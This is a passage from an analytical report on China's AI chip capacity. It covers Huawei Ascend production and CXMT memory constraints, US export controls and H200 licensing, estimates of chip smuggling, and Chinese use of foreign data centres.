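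CXMT has since made some progress. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was producing HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, on a small scale. In late October, Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relayed a Reuters report that 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E worked, against about 70% at SK Hynix, and that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. One source told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production is possible in 2027.

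A yield of 20–30% is slightly better than SemiAnalysis's model implied, since SemiAnalysis expected the newer memory to have lower yields than HBM3. But at the end of 2026, CXMT is only starting limited production of a memory that Nvidia's suppliers have sold in volume for years.

### Packaging

In the last stage, a packaging company mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that connects them with thousands of very short wires. A failure at this stage can waste every good part in the package. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work.

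China is in a better position in packaging than at the earlier stages. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls cover few of the main tools. Huawei will need these companies' skills, because it plans to give the 970, due in 2028, four times the arithmetic performance of the 950, while SMIC's transistors become only about 20% denser. Most of the remaining gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If performance rises in line with the number of transistors, a 970 would need about 2,700 mm² of logic, compared with 800 mm² in a 950.

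### Why the Ascend 950 comes in two versions

The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies but different memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists Huawei's specifications. The last two rows of the table below repeat the calculation from the first section, for one user of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
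| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| H100e | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 2.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 144 or 96 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Prefill of a 10,000-token prompt | 1.4 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Decode of a 1,000-token answer | 44 seconds | 17.5 seconds | 9 seconds |

The 950PR processes a prompt as quickly as the 950DT but takes two and a half times as long to generate the answer. Huawei sells it for prefill, where slow memory matters least, and for recommendation systems. Chinese official accounts describe the memory in both versions as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR more likely uses something close to LPDDR, the cheap low-power memory found in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic for HBM, and when production began in early 2026, CXMT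 was making plenty of LPDDR but hardly any HBM.

Huawei is putting the scarce HBM in the 950DT, which is due in the last quarter of 2026 and meant for decode and training. It also lists a 96 GB version with the same bandwidth as the 144 GB one. The smaller version probably has shorter memory stacks, which are easier for CXMT to make, and a given supply of memory will equip 50% more chips.

Lower prices narrow the gap with Nvidia for some uses. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. In practice Nvidia's lead is larger, because its software makes fuller use of the chips.

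In September 2025 Huawei announced the next two generations as well:

| Chip | Planned release | H100e | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 960 | Q4 2027 | 1.0 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2.0 | 288 | 14.4 |

Huawei has since moved the second generation to an earlier date. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the Ascend 960DT. This weakens an Epoch AI comparison in which the gap in 4-bit arithmetic between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips widens from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027. The 17.5-fold figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. If the 960DT arrives on time with the 4-bit speed in the 2025 roadmap, the gap will be about 9-fold.

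### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates production from the memory available for each chip. The H100e column shows the number of units multiplied by the approximate capacity of each chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
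| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million AI chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing capacity, so its total capacity is less than 4% of Nvidia's and less than that of Colossus 2 alone.

An additional 880,000 H100e would nearly double China's stock of domestically made chips, which ChinaTalk put at about 900,000 H100e at the end of 2025. It is also almost three times the 320,000 H100e that a frontier training run requires. But much of it would be poorly suited to such a run because the 950PRs have slow memory. The 950DTs, which Huawei designed for training, add up to only about 160,000 H100e.

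The 910Cs are a one-off. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024, and Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI works out what remains as follows:

1. At 16 GB each, 13 million stacks hold 208 million GB. Huawei received about 80% of this, or 166 million GB.
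2. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each from the stockpile. After allowing for the fifth of packages that fail, these used about 122 million GB.
3. The remaining 45 million GB are enough for about 280,000 working 910Cs.
4. Smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, which leaves enough for about 150,000 more.

The result depends heavily on the share of the stacks Huawei received. If it received 70% instead of 80%, it could make 130,000 fewer 910Cs in 2026. In either case, the stockpile, which accounts for almost 40% of Huawei's 2026 computing output, will be gone by 2027.

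### Output with Chinese HBM alone

Epoch AI also estimates the production Huawei could sustain by counting only the chips that CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, can supply with HBM. It then splits Nvidia's lead over Huawei into two parts, the difference in usable HBM and the difference in performance per gigabyte of HBM.

| Nvidia's output relative to Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
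| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Arithmetic per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total arithmetic (product of the rows above) | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Bandwidth per GB | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total bandwidth (usable HBM times bandwidth per GB) | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026 almost the whole gap comes from the quantity of memory. By 2028 CXMT should be making far more HBM with better yields, but Nvidia's chips will provide much more computing per gigabyte, while Huawei's will provide less. Huawei's 96 GB 950DT provides about 0.53 H100e per 100 GB of HBM. The 960, a better chip with 288 GB, provides about 0.35, so Huawei will get a third less computing from the same supply of memory.

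The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is smaller in memory bandwidth than in computing power, because Huawei's memory is closer to Nvidia's than its logic chips are. Huawei's 96 GB 950DT moves 42 GB a second for each gigabyte of memory, compared with 28 for Nvidia's B300. Nvidia's Rubin moves far more, but the average across Nvidia's 2026 production is about the same as the 950DT's figure. Measuring Huawei's capacity in H100 equivalents therefore understates its ability to serve models.

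Huawei's output would grow from about 120,000 H100 equivalents in 2026 to just under a million in 2028, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output would rise from 1.4% to 3.2% of Nvidia's.

### Testing the forecast

Estimates of Huawei's production are unreliable even for the recent past. For 2025, they range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (Patel and colleagues). Epoch AI uses 800,000. Its figure for 2026 matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million, and falls between McGuire's two scenarios of 1 million and 2 million. However, half of the 2026 figure rests on a report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 950PRs, and those shipments could be delayed.

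SemiAnalysis's 2025 forecast has held up fairly well. The firm predicted that CXMT would make enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, close to the newer estimate of 240,000 950DTs. It also predicted that Huawei would make fewer than 1 million chips that year without more foreign HBM. That now looks too low, because Huawei found a use for slower memory, which SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

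The estimate for Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. These assumptions reduce the estimated number of 950DTs in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The October news about CXMT suggests that this caution was justified, and 240,000 may even be too high.

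Price increases also suggest a memory shortage. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% in September as memory costs rose, Popa reports. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cited a report by The Information that the Ascend 960DT would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and that Huawei had asked some customers to find the memory themselves.

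The same report describes how smugglers get high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China. US rules ban the export of HBM on its own, but the restrictions on a packaged chip depend on its processor. Smugglers therefore have packaging companies attach Korean HBM to processors too weak for any data centre, then ship the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory, cracking or warping many of the stacks.

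A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a 36 GB stack, the eight stacks in a 960DT would cost $32,000, more than the assumed price of a complete 950DT. At such prices, smuggling can supply memory for valuable training chips but not for a mass market. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, which would raise its output to 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts the cost of that memory at over $40 billion, assuming $15 per gigabyte, but at the broker's price it would cost around $300 billion.

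### Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers

Companies other than Huawei made a little over a fifth of the domestic computing capacity in ChinaTalk's count. Cambricon's chips are popular with Chinese technology companies, especially ByteDance. Alibaba and Baidu design chips partly for their own data centres. Biren, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX are smaller suppliers.

China's other chip designers compete with Huawei for the same wafers and memory, so they add less to the national total than one might expect from their number. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028. If the other designers get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, China would make about 1.5 million H100e with domestic HBM in 2028, roughly the capacity of one Colossus 2.

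Cambricon has plenty of demand, but its latest quarterly sales fell short of expectations as the supply of chips tightened. Alibaba may be better protected. Its cloud division owns nearly 4% of CXMT and is one of CXMT's main customers, according to Wang and colleagues. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that gives Alibaba any priority for HBM. CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to several chip designers, so Huawei will not automatically get most of the new supply.

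### Huawei's own memory design

Chinese analysts are more hopeful about memory than SemiAnalysis or Epoch AI, mainly because of a design that Huawei will present at a chip conference in February 2027. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the design has 4,096 data connections per stack, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. It joins five layers of silicon by hybrid bonding, which presses copper pads together without solder and allows many more connections in the same area.

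中财网's *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026) cites analysts who think this design doesn't need advanced lithography and could ease the manufacturing bottleneck for Chinese AI chips. It adds that the Ascend 960's bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s will exceed that of Nvidia's B300. Wang and colleagues agree that custom memory from Huawei and CXMT could close the bandwidth gap.

The speed claim may be right, since a wider connection can compensate for slower memory dies. But the B300 is a weak comparison, because its successor, Rubin, already has 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth. More importantly, the design doesn't give CXMT more wafers or better yields, and a conference paper is not evidence of mass production. Huawei sends customers looking for Korean stacks at $4,000 each, which it would have little reason to do if it could already make this memory in quantity.

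Observers quoted by Ma in the state-run *Global Times* call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, whatever Washington does, and expect much larger breakthroughs within three years as Chinese designers, toolmakers and packaging companies expand together. They seem right about the direction, since CXMT's planned wafer capacity alone could plausibly let it make 20 times as much HBM in 2028 as in 2025. But Nvidia would reach nearly 100 million H100e a year over the same period.

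### A high case for 2030

Epoch AI also models a scenario in which China's memory industry grows faster than analysts expect. In this scenario, Chinese companies can start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, about 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100e in 2030, which is 12–18% of Nvidia's estimated output in 2028.

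This case assumes a future Ascend 980 that does eight times as much arithmetic as the 950, or about 4 H100e. Huawei would need 3 to 4.5 million of them. With transistors 20% denser than the 950's, each would need about 5,300 mm² of logic. At the 35% yield used above, Huawei would need 50,000 to 80,000 wafers a month, close to all the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have in 2027. Better yields would lower that number, but if Chinese memory is plentiful, SMIC could easily become the limit. Zhao made a similar forecast for the whole industry in November, saying that the supply of AI memory may catch up with demand after mid-2028, while processors and supporting chips may stay scarce.

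### Stacking logic

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of logic, a design it calls LogicFolding. Stacking can nearly double the number of transistors per square millimetre without finer printing, and signals travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across the die. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process this way by 2031.

Huawei is starting with phones. It reports that its 2026 Kirin processor, which folds only the most critical circuits, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and runs 13% faster. Epoch AI points out that Huawei measured the power saving at a lower clock speed, so the chip does not achieve the power and speed gains at the same time.

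Large AI chips are much harder to stack. When a factory bonds two whole wafers together, each stack works only if both its dies work. Even if no bond failed, with the yields in the earlier table, about half the stacks of phone dies would work (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 12% for 400 mm² dies and between 1% and 2% for 800 mm² dies. A factory can avoid most of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones, but it must then place each die individually with extreme precision. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone processor, and the lower layer has no direct path to the cooling plate.

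China can still buy most of the equipment for two-layer stacks. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of the year. Export controls cover some of the tools for making vertical connections through silicon, which Huawei would need for stacks of three or more layers.

The first Ascend with stacked logic, the 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using a TSMC process about twice as dense as SMIC's.

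## Foreign chips in China: licensed sales and smuggling

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government approved the sale of about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Together they have at least as much computing capacity as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Few of the approved chips have reached mainland China, because Beijing restricts imports, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. Smugglers have probably delivered far more computing capacity, equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's median estimate.

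### What the US rules measured

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that reached two thresholds. The Commerce Department scored a chip's processing power by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992. The other threshold was 600 gigabytes a second for the links between chips, which matter most in large training clusters.

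Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and almost the same computing speed. It could sell them in China for a year. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on link speed and began requiring a licence for any chip that scored 4,800 or more, and for many weaker chips that had high computing power for their die size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400. The H20 has fast links and fast memory because the new rule limited neither.

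ChinaTalk estimates how many of each chip Chinese companies bought:

| Chip | Arithmetic score | Link speed (GB/s) | Legal sales ended | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

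The 2022 rule left a large gap. In one year, Chinese companies bought H800s with about half the total computing capacity of all the H20s they bought later, though they bought less than a tenth as many chips. The 2023 rule did much more to limit computing speed but little to limit the serving of models to users, for which the H20 is a good chip. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, Epoch AI estimates, while Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs.

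In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales. It allowed sales again in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. Since then, powerful American chips have needed approval from both governments to enter China legally.

### The H200 licences

Nvidia's H200 does as much arithmetic as the H100 and has more and faster memory. It came out in 2023 and is a generation behind Blackwell, but it is better than any chip China makes in quantity. It counts as 1 H100e, twice the figure for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and has about 20% more memory bandwidth than the Huawei chip. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

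In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export certain AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (the measure of computing power used in US export controls) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. These include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but not Nvidia's B200.

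The rule also sets conditions on sales. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. Sales to China may not exceed 50% of the number of chips sold in the United States, and the buyer may not use the chips for military purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

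The US government also collects a 25% tariff on the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia pays the tariff when it brings them into the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a tariff on imports avoids that problem.

Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public on 19 November. The approvals include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all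 four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

The news site EconoTimes (2026) points out that the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that any were sent. Former US official Chris McGuire nevertheless described the chips as "sent to China" when he called it "astonishing" that over 30% of them went to such companies.

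Critics also question how carefully the Commerce Department reviewed the applications. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, pushed staff to speed up approvals, sometimes over other departments' objections. The department says its rule imposes significant additional security requirements.

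### Beijing's limits and Nvidia's halt

Nvidia prepared for large sales, and Huang said in March 2026 that it was restarting H200 production for Chinese customers (Gerut, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, 2026). By May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, but none had received any. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports so far were "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026) and that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

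The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-approved chips outside the mainland. In practice that meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

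Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, pending Beijing's permission. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts, a third of the IT power of Colossus 2.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them and had included none in its sales forecast, but she didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations about a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, which renewed calls in Washington for tighter controls. A few days after Kress's remarks, Nvidia repeated that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

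| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sales requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Sales approved in the same period | 879,000 |
| Reportedly held in Hong Kong, early November | 600,000 |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October, at an assumed $30,000 per chip | 80,000 |
| Known deliveries to each of several large Chinese companies | 10,000 |

Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with the report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Hardly any H200s had reached Hong Kong by mid-July, so nearly all of the 600,000 would have had to arrive after that. If Nvidia had sold them all during the quarter, the price would work out at $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price. Either Nvidia hasn't yet recorded most of those chips as sales, or the reported number is far too high. The deliveries to Chinese companies fit the sales figure much better, since eight companies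 with 10,000 chips each would account for all of it at $30,000 per chip.

H200s on the mainland therefore probably amount to less than 100,000 H100e. If China had admitted all 879,000 approved chips, they would have added more than 40% to the roughly 2 million H100e it had at the end of 2025.

### How researchers estimate smuggling

Large-scale smuggling began after the October 2023 rule ended sales of the H800. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Congress in 2025 that industry sources put the start of large operations in early 2024. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

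Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total chip smuggling into China in two ways, from chips diverted out of the legal supply chain and from chips that reach Chinese buyers.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI adds up the chips described in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, for a total of about 157,000 (282,000 H100e). It reduces this total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators have discovered (median 25%, 90% range 10–80%). No one has measured this share for chips, so Epoch AI looked at detection rates for other crimes, such as tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

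Most of the uncertainty comes from the assumed share of smuggling that investigators have discovered. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, about four times the roughly 130,000 H100e of known smuggling counted as real in the model. If investigators had discovered 80% of all smuggling, the total would be only about 165,000 H100e, and if they had discovered 10%, it would be 1.3 million.

Epoch AI estimates resales by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. These ranges come from an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from journalists who found 70 to 100 sellers. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The advertised stock suggested around 100,000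 H100s in total, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

| Estimate, through 2025 | Chips | H100e, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion | | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, and a high figure from one often offsets a low figure from the other, so the combined range is narrower than either estimate's own range. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the two estimates' errors were independent. Some of the same chips and cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the combined range suggests.

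ChinaTalk used CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. It ran the simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing every unknown at random from a plausible range, and got a median of 312,000 H100e. The simulation had given 240,000 before news broke of a single large case involving the American server maker Supermicro. Another discovery of that size could raise the estimate by a similar amount.

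Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing capacity, because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. *Financial Times* reporting from China supports that assumption. It found that dealers sold at least $1 billion of banned chips between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking the H20, and that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most popular. The similarity of the two totals only weakly confirms either, since both groups built on CNAS's model.

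### The main cases and the Malaysian route

Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's list of allegations. The larger involves Supermicro and accounts for about 141,000 H100e. US prosecutors allege that employees sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that could neither store nor use so many, and that brokers sent most of them to China. The indictment traces only $510 million of servers to China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the servers sent to China were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

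The evidence on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips, about 111,000 H100e, may have gone to China, but nobody has shown publicly that they did. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's hidden owners may have ties to China.

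Counting chips at a site doesn't always reveal smuggling, because smugglers prepare for inspections. Allen describes a method that The Information uncovered in 2024, in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines, so that every server would appear to be in place.

Most documented shipments are small. C4ADS found 50 shipments that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, and the average shipment was worth about as much as one eight-chip server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 banned chips in about six months, as part of much larger equipment contracts. Public records can therefore confirm that the trade is widespread, but cover only a tiny part of the volume Epoch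 AI estimates.

Customs data capture more of the smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz examines a gap of about $3.2 billion between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. China doesn't ban the sale of these chips, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, while exporters have to hide them from Malaysian customs. If all the servers contained AI chips, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate.

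Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025 and has begun to intercept some. In June 2026 its customs officers seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure in October. If each of the 72 servers held eight chips, smuggling the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate would have taken about 800 shipments of that size.

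Enforcement is getting stricter. Malaysia said it was cooperating with Singapore and the United States (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). On 16 November the US government began to require licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Epoch AI thinks the break-up of several large smuggling operations may already have reduced the flow of chips.

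### Using smuggled chips in large clusters

A frontier training run needs about 320,000 H100e, roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. There is no public evidence that any company has gathered that many in one place. The biggest deals in Epoch AI's list of brokers involve 2,400 to 4,800 chips, and many sellers offer a few dozen a month. A cluster built from such lots may mix chip generations and server designs, which are harder to link together, and the slowest chips can delay the rest.

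Repairs are another difficulty. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and that nobody outside China knows how well other engineers could maintain one. If 5% of chips failed in a year, a cluster of 10,000 would lose more than one a day. Each failure can stop a training run until the operator replaces the chip. Without a warranty, the operator has to keep spares or buy them from smugglers, who charge up to twice the manufacturer's price.

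These problems make a smuggled cluster more expensive and less reliable, but it can still be useful. If the prosecutors are right about Supermicro, a single channel delivered complete servers worth over a billion dollars, enough to equip several clusters with tens of thousands of matching chips. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. Smaller clusters are also enough for experiments, serving users and generating attempts in reinforcement learning. Smuggling can therefore support much of a lab's work even if it can't supply the largest training runs.

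### The argument over licensed sales

Opponents of H200 sales say the sales strengthen China's AI companies and armed forces. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing in January that if the chips "were sold freely", China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". Witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was about to take the lead but agreed that better chips would help it. In April, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chair of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that export controls had strengthened America's advantage. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that Mast's committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block such sales to China and ban sales of Blackwell chips there for two years.

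Supporters of licensed sales argue that China will build its own chip industry faster if it can't buy American chips. Chinese companies that buy H200s might otherwise buy from Huawei, and developers who use Nvidia's chips keep writing software for them. Sales also bring in revenue, including the 25% payment. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opposed Mast's bill and endorsed the claim in a post that the bill would limit the president's ability to position the United States favourably against China, ArcaMax reports.

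Selling H200s to China would probably not slow Huawei down in 2026. A memory shortage limits how many chips Huawei can make, and it could probably sell all of them even with H200s on the market. For now, each imported H200 would therefore mostly add to China's computing capacity rather than replace a Chinese chip. The approved sales would have added roughly as much capacity as China gains from Huawei this year.

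The effect over several years is harder to judge. Cheaper competition would cut Huawei's profits and leave it with less to invest. But CXMT, whose memory supply limits Huawei's output, earns its money from ordinary DRAM, so H200 sales would do little to slow its expansion.

The Chinese government seems to agree with American supporters of the sales that imports could hurt its chip industry, since it is holding back H200s even though its companies are short of computing capacity. But because Beijing controls imports, it can let in enough chips to relieve the worst shortages and keep the rest of the market for Huawei, which limits how dependent the United States can make China. Chinese companies also have reason to be cautious about relying on American chips, because they lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and to new H200 shipments 19 months later.

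Supporters can also argue that legal sales undercut smugglers. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025. However, the licences don't cover the Blackwell chips that smugglers' customers want most.

For an individual lab, the difference between approved and delivered chips matters more than any of these arguments. The 150,000 new, matching chips approved for Tencent would have given it almost half the capacity needed for a frontier training run. The 10,000 H200s it is known to have received provide about 3% of what such a run needs.

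## Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad

Chinese companies can use AI chips that they cannot import by renting them abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 1.03 million H100e this way, over a third of its total for China. The largest known sites are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. US export rules did not cover these rentals until 19 November 2026, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

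### How renting avoided the shipping rules

A rental can involve three companies. One provides the building, electricity and cooling, and a cloud company obtains the chips and runs them there. The third is the Chinese customer, which pays to use the chips. Its engineers send programs and data over a network and receive the results. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a *New York Times* report of one such arrangement, in which Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL.

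Under the older rules, an exporter needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for delivery to a subsidiary in Malaysia. The exporter could sell them without a licence to a cloud company from Malaysia, Singapore or the United States for delivery in Malaysia.

Letting a Chinese customer use the chips remotely did not count as an export. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 Commerce Department opinion that export regulations do not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The department confirmed that view in 2014, long before it restricted AI chips.

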